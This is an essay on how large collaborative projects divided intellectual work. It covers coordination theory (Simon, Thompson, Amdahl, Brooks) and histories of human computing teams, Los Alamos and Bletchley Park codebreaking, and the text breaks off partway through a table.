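# What large collaborative projects show about dividing intellectual work

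## What it means to divide intellectual work

Dividing intellectual work means giving different people different parts of one problem, such as a calculation, a design or a proof, and combining the results. The best-documented large examples are the teams who computed mathematical tables by hand, the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, the Polymath projects in which mathematicians worked on open problems together online, and large open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. In such projects, some kinds of work are easily spread over many people, while others stay with a few. What distinguishes these kinds of work, and do the few keep their role because the task requires it or only because they are more visible? Developers who run many copies of one AI system on a single problem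 now face the same questions.

A table of logarithms may have ten thousand entries. Once someone has written out the procedure, a hundred people can compute a hundred entries each without needing to know what the others are doing. A proof may instead depend on one idea, such as restating a hard question about numbers as an easier one about shapes. To have that idea, a person may need to hold both subjects in mind at once. Putting a hundred people on the problem improves the odds that one of them will have the idea, but they can't divide the work of having it among themselves.

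### Cutting up, fitting together and checking

Decomposition means cutting a task into parts that different people can do, and integration means fitting the finished parts into one working result. An interface is the agreed form in which one part's output reaches another, so that neither side needs to know how the other works. For example, someone who receives a column of figures to ten decimal places can use it without knowing who calculated it or how. Verification effort is the work needed to find out whether a contribution is correct and usable. An integrator is someone who understands enough of the whole task to divide it, reconcile the parts or change the plan.

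Planning the parts of a project and testing them, separately and together, can take more effort than producing them. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1975) drew on his experience managing IBM's OS/360 operating system to give a rule of thumb for software schedules: a third of the time for planning, a sixth for writing the program, and about a quarter each for testing the components and the assembled system. Writing the program therefore takes the smallest share of the time. Brooks also estimated that a program costs at least three times as much when it has to serve as a component of a larger system, because its inputs and outputs must fit exact interfaces and there are many more combinations to test. These are one manager's estimates, based on software from the 1960s.

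The value of a quick check is easier to put in numbers. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time, at about fifty tries each, and open the safe after about five hundred.

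A burglar with nine accomplices can divide the search for a safe's combination whether or not the dials click at their correct settings. Without clicks, they can share out the combinations, but each person still has to try about five billion billion on average. With clicks, each person can take one dial, and the safe opens once the slowest of the ten has found the right setting, which takes about ninety tries on average and never more than a hundred. The clicks make the difference because they show whether one dial is right while the other nine are still wrong. Simon thought that partial results showing recognizable progress help a person searching for a proof in the same way. His safe is an extreme case, since a click takes no effort to detect and never misleads. A long mathematical argument may take an expert nearly as much effort to check as it took to write, and then each extra contributor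 gives someone more to check.

### What the parts need from one another

The usual classification of dependence between parts comes from the sociologist James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967). *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999), which reconstructs the book's argument in formal logic, lists his three types of interdependence (pooled, sequential and reciprocal) and the means of coordination that suit them (standardization, plan and mutual adjustment, respectively).

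In pooled interdependence, people do their parts independently and someone adds the parts together. In vote counting, for example, a slow count at one polling station doesn't affect the count at the next. The counters only need to share a rule about which ballots are valid. This use of a shared rule is called coordination by standardization.

In sequential interdependence, each part needs the output of the one before it. For example, a household must wash its sheets before drying them, and dry them before ironing them. With several loads, three people can work at once and finish the pile sooner, but each sheet still takes the same time to wash, dry and iron. People coordinate such work by plan, meaning they follow a schedule.

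Reciprocal interdependence is the hardest type to coordinate, because the parts keep changing one another's requirements and people must settle them together. Suppose two people design a kitchen, one responsible for the plumbing and the other for the cupboards. Moving the sink moves the pipes, the pipes limit where the cooker can go, and the cooker's position may require moving the sink back. Neither person can finish first, so they have to talk, which is what mutual adjustment amounts to. Because talking takes a lot of time and effort, Thompson expected organizations to put people with reciprocal work into the same small group before arranging anything else. People must also communicate to set up and maintain standards and plans, as the encyclopedia entry *Coordination* points out.

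The type of a task is not always fixed. If the two kitchen designers agree that the sink goes under the window and will stay there, they can split much of the remaining work into jobs that each can do alone. An interface is a decision of this sort. It turns reciprocal work into pooled or sequential work, but it also rules out some designs, so whoever makes the decision needs to know enough about both sides to guess which designs they can give up.

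Intellectual work can be divided successfully only where the connections between the parts are weak. Simon called this condition near-decomposability and defined it precisely. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible, so each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in an aggregate way over a long one.

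Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. During that slow second stage, one thermometer per room is enough. Simon also described the building with a matrix, a square grid of numbers in which each entry gives the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or small.

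In Simon's account, departments in an organization act like insulating walls between rooms. A group inside good walls can work undisturbed for a while, and what it eventually needs from other groups is a summary, like a single thermometer reading of a room's temperature. Simon noted that very few conceivable systems can be divided this way, although he believed that such systems are common in nature. He also allowed for exceptions. Most industries in an economy trade heavily with only a few others, but household consumption is strongly connected to nearly all of them. A design project can have a similar element, such as the total weight of an aircraft, to which every component adds, so someone has to monitor it for all the groups.

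Good boundaries between parts also protect work against interruption. Simon told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose telephones keep ringing. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he takes a call. Assuming a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. This estimate omits the work in Hora's successful assemblies, and including it lowers the ratio to about two thousand. In a project whose contributors have only an hour to spare or leave halfway, the equivalent of Hora's unit is a result that still holds after its maker leaves and that a stranger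 can build on.

### Two limits on adding people

Even a well-divided task usually contains serial steps, which extra people cannot shorten. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, studied the limit such steps place on machines with many processors. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for housekeeping, such as moving and arranging data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third of its size. If a program spends between a seventh and a fifth of its time on sequential work, it can never run more than five to seven times faster, however many processors it has.

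Amdahl's paper contained no equations. Later writers put the argument into the formula that now carries his name. If p is the share of the work that splits and n is the number of workers, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a job would take one person 100 days, and 90 days of that work can be divided among people, the divisible fraction p is 0.9. A hundred people would finish the divisible part in 0.9 days, but the other 10 days of work would remain. The job would take 10.9 days, a speedup of about 9.2. Even a million people would need slightly more than 10 days, so the speedup can never exceed 10.

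Amdahl's formula overstates the speedup by leaving out the time needed to hand out the work and gather it in, but it may also understate the speedup by holding the size of the job fixed. Gustafson (1988) made the second objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, citing results from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Three physics programs there had serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. On a machine with 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula would give them speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the laboratory reported 1,016 to 1,021. The reported speedups were higher because scientists with a larger machine run a larger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps. This increases the work that can be split, while program loading and other serial work stay about the same.

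Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and let the job grow. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and p′ is the rest, the scaled speedup with n workers is s′ + p′n. When s′ is a tenth and there are a hundred workers, the speedup is 90.1, whereas Amdahl's formula gives 9.2 for a serial share of a tenth. The two figures do not conflict, because Gustafson's compares the times a hundred workers and one worker would need for the enlarged job, while Amdahl's keeps the job the same size. Which formula applies to a human project depends on what its members want. People who would be glad of a table with ten times as many entries can use ten times as many computers. People who want one particular theorem, or one weapon before a war ends, cannot enlarge the job to suit the staff, so the serial steps limit how much faster they can finish.

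The other limit concerns talk. If everyone on a project must coordinate separately with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| People | Speedup if 90 percent of the work splits | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 45 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 499,500 |

Brooks used this count to explain why months and workers are not interchangeable. He wrote that they are interchangeable in reaping wheat or picking cotton, because the workers don't need to communicate with one another. In programming, the effort of communicating can cancel everything gained by dividing the work. New people also need training, which takes up the time of someone who already knows the work. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule programmers call Brooks's law, though he said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

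Brooks worked through an example. Three people have four months for a job of twelve person-months, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the experienced programmers spends a month training them, so three person-months go to training that was not in the original estimate. The work also has to be redivided among five people instead of three, which wastes some of what the team had already finished. At the end of the third month, the five have more than seven person-months of work and one month left, and the product is as late as if the manager had added no one. The conclusion depends on the newcomers arriving late and not knowing the project. Brooks did not claim that a project that starts large must be slower than one that starts small, and he calculated that even ten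 exceptionally good programmers would have needed about ten years to build OS/360.

The pair count is an upper limit on conversations, and projects seldom come near it. Suppose a hundred people are split into ten groups of ten, everyone talks to everyone else in their own group, and the ten group leaders also talk among themselves. Each group has 45 pairs and so do the leaders, which makes 495 in all, a tenth of 4,950. Brooks held that the whole purpose of organization was to reduce communication. Specialized roles also help to do this. Brooks favoured Harlan Mills's proposal for programming teams modelled on an operating theatre, in which one "surgeon" designs and writes the program and about nine others edit, test, keep records or build tools for him. Such a team needs a far simpler pattern of communication than a team of equals.

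These savings put a burden on the group leaders, because whatever one group of ten needs to know about another has to pass through two of them. A leader who does not see why a detail matters will not pass it on. Brooks thought the tree-shaped organization chart was a barely passable approximation of how people on a project communicate, and he attributed the many committees and task forces in large organizations to this mismatch.

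Even then, people disagreed about how much workers should know beyond their own part. David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, held that programmers work best when shielded from the inner details of everyone else's parts. Brooks agreed that precise interfaces are good design but called dependence on their perfection "a recipe for disaster", since people find errors in an interface by looking at the parts on both sides of it. On OS/360 he had every programmer receive the complete project documents. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and some 150 changed pages arrived per day, until the project moved to microfiche. Sharing everything takes up working hours in reading, but shielding programmers lets mistakes at the boundaries survive longer.

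### Five questions, and what case histories can prove

The great projects differ so much in subject and period that a comparison needs fixed points. Five questions supply them.

1. Who cut up the task? It may have been one person in advance, a small group that kept revising the plan, or the contributors as they went along.
2. What was one unit of work, and how much did a person have to understand before doing it?
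3. How did anyone check a unit, and did checking cost much less than doing?
4. Who assembled the results?
5. What could nobody hand out?

Histories of real projects are good evidence that a piece of intellectual work can be divided, because one example is enough to show it. If people who knew little mathematics produced a correct table, then the work of making that table can be divided. Histories are much weaker evidence that work can't be divided, or that a project could not have done without a certain person. If nobody handed out a piece of work, that may be only because nobody tried.

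The historical record is also biased towards successful projects, because failed collaborations leave few documents and attract few historians. A feature that many famous projects share, such as a forceful leader, may therefore have been just as common among the failures. Credit tends to go to people who were already well known, which distorts the answers to the first and fourth questions in particular.

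Head counts are also a poor guide to how many people shared in a project's thinking. More than a thousand people were working on OS/360 at its peak, but Brooks's figure includes clerks, secretaries and machine operators, who were necessary to the project, along with the programmers.

No project was run twice, so it is hard to isolate the effect of how the work was divided. Brooks met this difficulty in figures that John Harr of Bell Telephone Laboratories had published on four programs for an electronic telephone exchange. The two control programs had 83 and 60 programmers, who each produced around 600 words of finished code a year. The two language translators had 9 and 13 programmers, who each produced over 2,200. The control programs were surely more complex, which could explain both their larger staffs and their slower pace, so the figures don't show that the large groups lost their time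 in coordination. "Which is cause and which is effect?" Brooks asked, and he answered that one can't be sure. The nearest thing to an experiment is a change within a single project, as when a leader leaves, the project is reorganized halfway through, or a second group takes up the same problem independently. Even then, something else has usually changed at the same time.

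## Teams of human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations, often as one of a team. *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, by the historian David Alan Grier (2001), begins the history of these teams with Halley's comet. Edmond Halley knew that Jupiter and Saturn disturb the comet's path, but he never found a simple expression for their effect, so his forecast of its next return was rough. In June 1757 the astronomer Joseph Lalande decided to calculate a precise date for the return, and he asked the mathematician Alexis Clairaut for help with the method, according to BookOfProofs' *Lepaute, Nicole-Reine Etable de Labrière*.

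### Three people and a comet

To get a date from Clairaut's mathematical model of the orbit, someone had to calculate the comet's path numerically, step by step. In 1758 Clairaut, Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute did this together for nearly five months at a table in the Luxembourg Palace in Paris. Lalande and Lepaute calculated the orbits and gravitational pulls of Jupiter and Saturn while Clairaut calculated the comet's orbit, according to a review in The New Atlantis of Grier's book *When Computers Were Human*. A planet's pull on the comet depends on both their positions at the time, so the two sets of figures had to match.

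In November Clairaut announced that the comet would reach perihelion, its closest point to the sun, on 13 April 1759 (MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, gives 15 April). It did so on 13 March, 31 days early, an error of about a thousandth of the time since its previous visit in 1682. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell noted that Clairaut had asked for a month's leeway because he had worked in haste, and the error was about that large. More careful arithmetic would not have removed the whole error, since nobody yet knew of Uranus and Neptune, which also pull on the comet.

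The mathematician Jean d'Alembert dismissed the calculation as "more laborious than deep". Grier thinks it was important because it showed that several people could work on parts of one long computation at the same time. However, the work was divided among experts. Cosmos' *Unforgotten sisters* points out that such work required knowledge of physics and mathematics and could not be done by mechanically applying a rule, so Clairaut could hardly have found a hundred more people with the skills of Lalande and Lepaute.

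### De Prony's tables and the method of differences

In 1793 the French revolutionary government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for new logarithmic and trigonometric tables. Its reform of weights and measures divided the right angle into a hundred parts instead of ninety, which made the old trigonometric tables awkward to use. The order also included logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000, to twelve decimal places. De Prony later said he took his plan from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one small step.

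The plan relied on the method of differences, which produces a table by addition alone. The table below uses the squares of the whole numbers as a simple example. Each first difference is the gap between consecutive squares, and each second difference is the gap between consecutive first differences.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
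| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2, so a person who has the top row can produce the rest without multiplying. To get the square of 6, the person adds 11 to 25, which gives 36. The person then adds 2 to 11 to get the next first difference, 13, and adds 13 to 36 to get 49, the square of 7. Each new row takes two additions, which someone who has never heard of squares can do.

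Over a short stretch of a table, the high-order differences of logarithms are nearly constant. To eight decimals, the two third differences for the logarithms of 100 to 104 are both 0.00000082. A computer can therefore treat a high-order difference as fixed for a while, but must then start again from a value that someone has calculated directly. De Prony's staff used such a value, which historians call a pivot, every 200 entries in the main table of logarithms.

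De Prony organized the work in three tiers, which Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, reconstructed from the manuscripts and staff lists. In the top tier, five or six mathematicians, among them Adrien-Marie Legendre, worked out the formulas and decided how many digits to carry. The middle tier, calculators who knew calculus, used the formulas to compute the pivots and starting differences, wrote these on sheets, and checked the sheets when they came back. The computers in the third and largest tier filled in the entries between the pivots by adding and subtracting.

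The pivots let many people work at once. Between two pivots, each entry depended on the one before it, so one computer had to calculate all 200 in order. But the next 200 had their own pivot, so another computer could start on them straight away. The 190,000 logarithms from 10,000 to 200,000 made 950 independent stretches, so the work had pooled interdependence, like a vote count. Smith's pin makers each did a different step and passed the pin along, but de Prony's computers, as Roegel observes, all did the same job on different numbers.

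The method also spreads mistakes. Suppose the computer with the squares writes 12 instead of 11 for the difference after 25. The next squares come out as 37, 51 and 67 instead of 36, 49 and 64, and by the square of 10 the error has grown to 5. Over 200 entries, an error of one unit in a first difference grows to 200 units, in a second difference to 19,900, and in a third difference to more than 1.3 million. The mathematicians had to allow for this by carrying extra decimal places in the higher differences, since a computer who only added and subtracted could not work out how many were needed.

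Two sections of calculators and computers did the same work independently so that their results could be compared, which doubled the labour. Checking that the last entry in each stretch agrees with the next pivot takes much less work. In the example of the squares, anyone who knows that 10 times 10 is 100 can see that 105 is wrong, though not where the mistake is. Neither check helps much if the plan is at fault. Roegel concluded that de Prony had left a good deal unspecified, even for people who only added and subtracted, and that more care over some of the pivots would have made the tables more accurate.

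In 1801, de Prony wrote that there were 60 to 80 computers, and in 1832 he wrote that there were 150 to 200. Grier gives about 80. Roegel concluded from the salary lists that there were probably never more than 20 or 25. His estimate of the workload supports the lower figure. If a computer produced 100 correct values a day, calculating 400,000 values twice would take 8,000 days of work, or 16 people working for 500 days. A staff list from the end of 1795, when the tables were nearly finished, has 18 computers and verifiers alongside five mathematicians assigned to the tables. The project therefore had fewer computers per mathematician than the usual story suggests. The staff finished the tables around the middle of 1796, but the money ran out and nobody ever printed them in full.

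### The Mathematical Tables Project

The gap between planners and computers was much larger in the Mathematical Tables Project, which the Works Progress Administration, an American job-creation agency of the Depression years, set up in New York in 1938. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the project had a staff of 450 by 1940 and was the largest computing organization in the world. The Mathematical Association of America's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* puts the number of mathematicians at 12. The project produced 37 volumes of tables by NIST's count, while other accounts give 28, the number that Columbia University Press published.

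The tables may not have needed 450 people. NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* explains that the agency wanted to employ as many as possible and required labour-intensive methods, so most of the computers used pencil and paper even though desk calculators were fairly common by then. Few of the computers had finished high school. Grier adds that some obstructed the calculations and that a few cared more about forming a union. *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (Grier, 1998) points out that earlier computing groups had mostly employed educated assistants who could work independently. The American Nautical Almanac of the mid-nineteenth century, for example, sent instructions by post to skilled mathematicians who worked at home. In New York, the plan had to include anything the computers did not know.

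Gertrude Blanch did most of the work on the plan. She had a doctorate in mathematics but had found no job as a mathematician, and had spent about twenty years in business. The physicist Arnold Lowan, who directed the project, noticed her in his evening class on relativity and hired her. She led the planning committee, which turned each mathematical function into a procedure and each procedure into worksheets.

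Before the computers could start on a table, Lowan, Blanch and their colleagues had to find a method that used only simple arithmetic and break it into steps small enough for one person. They also had to calculate the initial values, and they reserved the project's few second-hand adding machines for this work. Then they had to match the steps to what people could do. Most of the computers only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division, according to NIST's *Prehistory*, a short account of the project.

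Many of the computers didn't understand negative numbers, so the planners used coloured pencils, black for positive and red for negative. According to a sign on the wall, black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and anyone with one of each had to hand the sheet to Group 2. Adding two numbers of opposite sign is a subtraction, and working out the sign of the answer takes some thought, but the people at the first table only had to notice that the colours differed.

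Blanch also needed to catch mistakes made by people who could not tell whether an answer was plausible. After one group had done a calculation, another checked it. Grier says she devised methods that checked themselves, as bookkeeping does. The table of squares has a check of this kind. The first differences from 0 up to the square of 5 are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and they must add to 25. If they don't, someone has made a mistake, which a checker can discover with one sum instead of repeating all the work. Lowan and Blanch also worked overtime to check results themselves. According to the NSA, users found few if any errors in the published volumes.

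Blanch ran optional lunch-hour classes that started with elementary arithmetic and went as far as calculus and the theory of differences. Those who took the whole course would have learned the mathematics behind their own worksheets, but the production system didn't depend on anyone attending.

### Hand computers and punched cards at Los Alamos

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, set up a computing group in the spring of 1943. It started with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists at the laboratory, and grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. Unlike the typical computers of the New York project, many of the early volunteers had degrees in mathematics or science, but Mary Frankel, their first supervisor, still wrote out each calculation in small steps. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan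 Project* (Archer, 2021) illustrates her sheets with the average of two numbers, a and b. Two rows show where to find a and b, each with a space for the value. A third row is for the sum, and the last is for half the sum.

Frankel split larger problems into parts for several computers to do at the same time and told them how many decimal places to keep. Most problems took a few hours to a few days. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), the group ran the more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked intermediate results.

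Late in 1943 the group had trouble calculating how neutrons spread through the oddly shaped pieces of uranium in one bomb design. The computers could do the arithmetic, but the physicists had only improvised methods to give them. In the summer of 1944 the physicists finally put the problem into a form that the group could work through quickly. A housing shortage had kept the laboratory from hiring more computers, so nobody found out how much a larger group would have helped without better methods.

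The laboratory ordered IBM punched-card machines, which read numbers from holes in cards, did one operation and punched the result. Their main job was to simulate an explosion that would compress the bomb's core. The simulation advanced in small steps of time. For each step, operators carried a deck of cards from machine to machine through about a dozen operations, and the resulting cards were the input for the next step. Before the machines arrived, the physicist Richard Feynman and his colleagues tested the procedure with the human computers. One person only added, another only multiplied, and each passed the result on by index card. They worked as fast as the planners expected the machines to. When the machines came in April 1944, Feynman staged a race, and the people kept up for about two days before they tired.

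When only one deck of cards was going round, most of the machines stood idle at any moment. The operators, soldiers with technical training, solved this by running two or three problems at once, slightly out of step, with each problem on cards of its own colour. Suppose there are three machines, each needs an hour per time step, and a problem has a hundred time steps. One problem takes 300 hours, and three problems run one after another take 900. If the operators start the three an hour apart, each problem still takes 300 hours, but all three are finished after 302.

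Archer reports that the group went from less than one problem a month to 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. Lewis gives the coloured cards much of the credit for cutting the time per problem from three months to about three weeks. But the cards can't explain why any single problem took less time to run. Twelve problems in four months is one every ten days, so with two or three in progress at once, each would have spent 20 to 30 days in the machine room. That fits Lewis's three weeks, so the individual runs must have become faster too. The operators had written other improvements into the procedure, and since November 1944 the group had been using better multiplying machines that required less card handling.

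Checking took less work here than in de Prony's tables, because the planners had chosen a procedure that tolerated small errors. Operators corrected only mistakes in the leading digits, since there was no time to repeat whole problems. When the simulated shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the arithmetic became too complicated for the machines, and hand computers took over until the wave was back in uniform material. The operators had to recognize these cases and pass them on, as the New York computers did when they had a red number and a black one.

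The operators found the coloured cards and the other improvements after Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on. He thought that knowing this made the difference. It may have, since Archer dates the disclosure to probably March 1945, just before output surged. But Feynman was crediting his own intervention, and he had taken over running the machines only that January, so the change of supervisor is another possible cause. The hand computers, whom nobody told, might have served as a comparison, but nobody kept track of their output.

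### What the planners did once

Measured in hours, these teams divided nearly all of their work. De Prony's computers did about five additions or subtractions for each entry, or roughly four million in total. Most of the thinking went into choosing the formulas, the spacing of the pivots and the number of digits, and the mathematicians made these choices once for a whole table. Similarly, the hundreds of people who filled in Blanch's worksheets applied her reasoning many times without having to work it out themselves.

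Some skilled work could also be divided among people. De Prony's calculators needed calculus to work out the pivots, but once they had the formulas, one could do the pivot for 50,000 while another did the one for 80,000. The people who carried out the plans sometimes improved them, as the operators at Los Alamos did. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Mary Clem, a computer at the Iowa State Statistical Lab with only a high school education, also invented a system of "zero checks" for finding errors.

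It is harder to tell whether more people could have shared the planning. De Prony had five or six mathematicians for it and Blanch had a committee, so neither project left it all to one person. But Roegel could not identify all of de Prony's mathematicians or establish how they split the work.

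## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Once Gertrude Blanch had planned a table, hundreds of people could spend months filling it in. The British codebreakers of the Second World War faced a new problem every day, because the German forces changed the settings of their cipher machines at midnight. The codebreakers worked for the Government Code and Cypher School, an intelligence agency based at Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire.

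The main German cipher machine was Enigma, which looked like a typewriter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and three rotating wheels to a reflector, then back by a different route to a lamp that showed the letter to send. At least one wheel turned at each press, so pressing the same key again usually gave a different letter. The recipient typed the cipher text into an identically set machine and got the original back. Copeland, in *Enigma*, puts the number of possible settings at more than a thousand million million.

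Everyone on a radio network used the same basic settings for the day. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician who joined the agency in 1939, realized that if the codebreakers found the settings behind one message, they could read everything else the network sent until midnight (Sale, *Gordon Welchman*). The hard part therefore had to be done only once per network per day, and the rest was routine.

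### From radio signal to intelligence report

Messages reached Bletchley through the Y Service, a separate organization of radio operators who listened to German frequencies and wrote down the Morse code. It had about 10,000 people, according to the historian Christopher Smith in *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021). Beaumanor, one of its largest stations, had 196 radio sets and some 1,300 operators. Interception was pooled work, since an operator listening to one frequency didn't need to know what was on the next. But someone had to choose which frequencies to cover, and in the autumn of 1943 a shortage of sets forced the codebreakers to give up one network entirely for a time.

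Messages reached Bletchley by teleprinter and motorcycle. Hut 6, which broke German army and air force Enigma, received 3,000 to 4,000 a day, according to *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*, a report by the 6812th Signal Security Detachment, an American army unit that worked for the hut. Registration Room staff logged each message and sorted it by network. Many people could sort at once, but they had to keep a common index, which helped the codebreakers find "kisses", messages that the Germans had sent twice in different settings or ciphers. If the codebreakers could already read one version, they had the text of the other.

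Next, codebreakers in groups called Watches looked for a crib, a guess at the German wording of part of a message. Then they had to work out where in the message the wording fell. Enigma's reflector helped, because it prevented the machine from turning a letter into itself. Suppose a codebreaker expects the word WETTER (weather) in a message that begins RWTOEXKJ. The word can't start at the first letter, because its third letter, T, would fall on a T. It can't start at the second, because W would fall on W. At the third, all six pairs of letters differ, so the word may start there.

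The Machine Room sent the crib to an outstation as wiring instructions called a menu. The outstation's bombes, which were electromechanical machines, searched for wheel settings consistent with the crib. Most of the operators were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. The American unit had ten bombes and gave each one an operator and a checker, who tested the result whenever the machine stopped. The machines could work on different menus or on parts of the same one.

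Once a bombe had found the day's settings, staff in the Decoding Room used them to decipher the messages. Each person could take a different message, so this work was also pooled. The German text went to Hut 3, where intelligence staff translated it and passed useful information to commanders, disguising its source. Sale's *A Virtual Tour of Bletchley Park* describes how, in the early years, people used broomsticks to push trays of paper through a wooden tunnel from Hut 6 to Hut 3. Several people could translate at once, though understanding one message might require knowledge of many others.

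Each message had to go through these stages in order, but thousands could be at different stages at once, like the decks of coloured cards at Los Alamos. The decoded texts went back to the Watches before they reached Hut 3, because codebreakers needed them to find cribs for the following days.

### Dividing the search among machines

The operator of an army or air force Enigma put three of five wheels into the machine, in any order, which allowed 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 arrangements. Each wheel could start in 26 positions, so every arrangement had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions. This gave 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 combinations of arrangement and starting position.

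The plugboard multiplied this number by billions. Alan Turing, the logician who designed the British bombe, found a way to reject wheel settings without knowing how the Germans had connected the plugboard's cables. Suppose the crib pairs W with T at one point in the message, T with X at another and X with W at a third. For a particular wheel setting, a codebreaker guesses which letter the plugboard joins to W. The wiring of the wheels then gives the letter joined to T, then the letter joined to X, and then the letter joined to W again. If this last letter differs from the guess, the guess is wrong. If all 26 possible guesses fail, no arrangement of the cables fits the crib, so the wheel setting is wrong.

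Welchman improved the design with a device called the diagonal board. Enigma's cables worked both ways, so if A was plugged to C, C was also plugged to A. The diagonal board applied this rule to every deduction, which produced more contradictions from the same crib, so the bombe could work with cribs that formed fewer loops. Like the clicks in Simon's safe, Turing and Welchman's method made it possible to test the wheels separately, while the plugboard was still unknown.

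The codebreakers could then divide the wheel arrangements among machines, because the result for one had no effect on the test for another. If a bombe takes 20 minutes to set up and test an arrangement, one machine needs 20 hours for all 60, ten machines need two hours, and sixty machines need 20 minutes. Checking also took little work compared with searching, since the right settings turned the cipher text into readable German.

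For the first two years there were too few bombes to divide the search in this way. In August 1940 Frank Birch, a veteran codebreaker, asked for ten, reporting Turing's view that this would be enough to break Enigma and keep it broken. A year later there were still only six, according to Smith's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (2014). The manufacturer, the British Tabulating Machine Company, had other urgent orders and quoted £7,500 per machine. Smith calculated that twelve cost as much as a year's pay for 225 codebreakers.

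The German navy's version of Enigma made the shortage worse. Its operators chose three wheels from eight, which gave 336 arrangements instead of 60. Hut 8, which worked on naval messages, therefore wanted a lot of time on the bombes, which Hut 6 also needed. The agency didn't set up a committee to allocate bombe time until 1942. Christopher Grey, who studies organizations, thinks the committee succeeded partly because many of its members had been friends since before the war.

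In December 1944, operators completed about 204,000 runs on about 130 standard bombes, up from 61,000 runs in May 1943, according to *The History of Hut 6*, the section's internal history. The outstations had begun sending in daily records of when each job arrived, started and finished. The history credits these records with part of the increase in output per machine, because they drew attention to delays that people could fix by changing their routines.

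### Finding a crib

Codebreakers could not divide the choice of a crib into 60 equal pieces, because the best cribs came from noticing the senders' habits, which often required earlier messages.

In October 1942 Hut 6 found weather reports from Kraków in the traffic of an SS network it called Orange. The reports ended with the times of sunrise and sunset. Codebreakers looked up the city's position in the Nautical Almanac, calculated the times and got a crib of about 50 letters. The crib's length also helped them find its position in the cipher text. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so they could rule out any position where a letter of the crib lined up with the same letter in the cipher text. Only about one wrong position in seven would pass this test by chance with a 50-letter crib.

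Another discovery about Orange required knowledge of two ciphers. SS concentration camps sent daily reports of prisoner numbers in a simple code that replaced digits with letters. In the spring of 1942 the codebreakers found that the SS took these letters from that day's Orange plugboard settings. From then on, anyone who broke the simple code knew how the plugboard was connected. According to *The History of Hut 6*, the codebreakers solved an average of 19 days of Orange traffic a month from May 1942 to January 1943. Then the reports moved to telegraph lines, which the Y Service couldn't intercept, and the average fell to seven.

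More people could read more messages and were more likely to notice a useful pattern, but the messages had to be decoded first. Hut 6 first broke Corncrake, a network concerned with tests of the V-2 rocket, in May 1944. The codebreakers had to solve several days' traffic by laborious methods before they noticed an opening form of address that worked much better. They eventually used it to solve two thirds of all their Corncrake days. A larger staff at the start could have shortened the laborious period, but the codebreakers would still have needed the first results to find the pattern.

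Hut 6 divided this work by network. It set up a Crib Room in 1940, and it usually assigned a new network to a "parent", who would get to know its traffic. The divisions were never complete, because a message on one network might also appear on another. From 1943 the Watches, which worked on current traffic, met daily with the research staff, who took on less familiar networks. In Thompson's terms, the parents' work was mostly pooled, but some of it required mutual adjustment. A break was a solution of one network's settings for one day, and the hut went from 79 breaks in one month of 1941 to 945 in one month of 1944.

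Extra bombes could replace some of this judgement. In the last eighteen months of the war, the codebreakers solved another SS network, Quince, almost daily by trying common addresses and signatures on the machines. According to the history, these "sledgehammer methods" took a lot of machine time. With more than a hundred bombes, a codebreaker could try several poor cribs instead of having to choose one good one, as was necessary with six.

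### Welchman's plan and the people it needed

Early in the war, Welchman realized that the agency would soon be able to read far more traffic than a small group could handle. He wrote a plan for a much larger organization and took it to Edward Travis, the deputy director, who approved it. Each codebreaking section would work with an intelligence section:

| Traffic | Codebreaking | Intelligence |
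|---|---|---|
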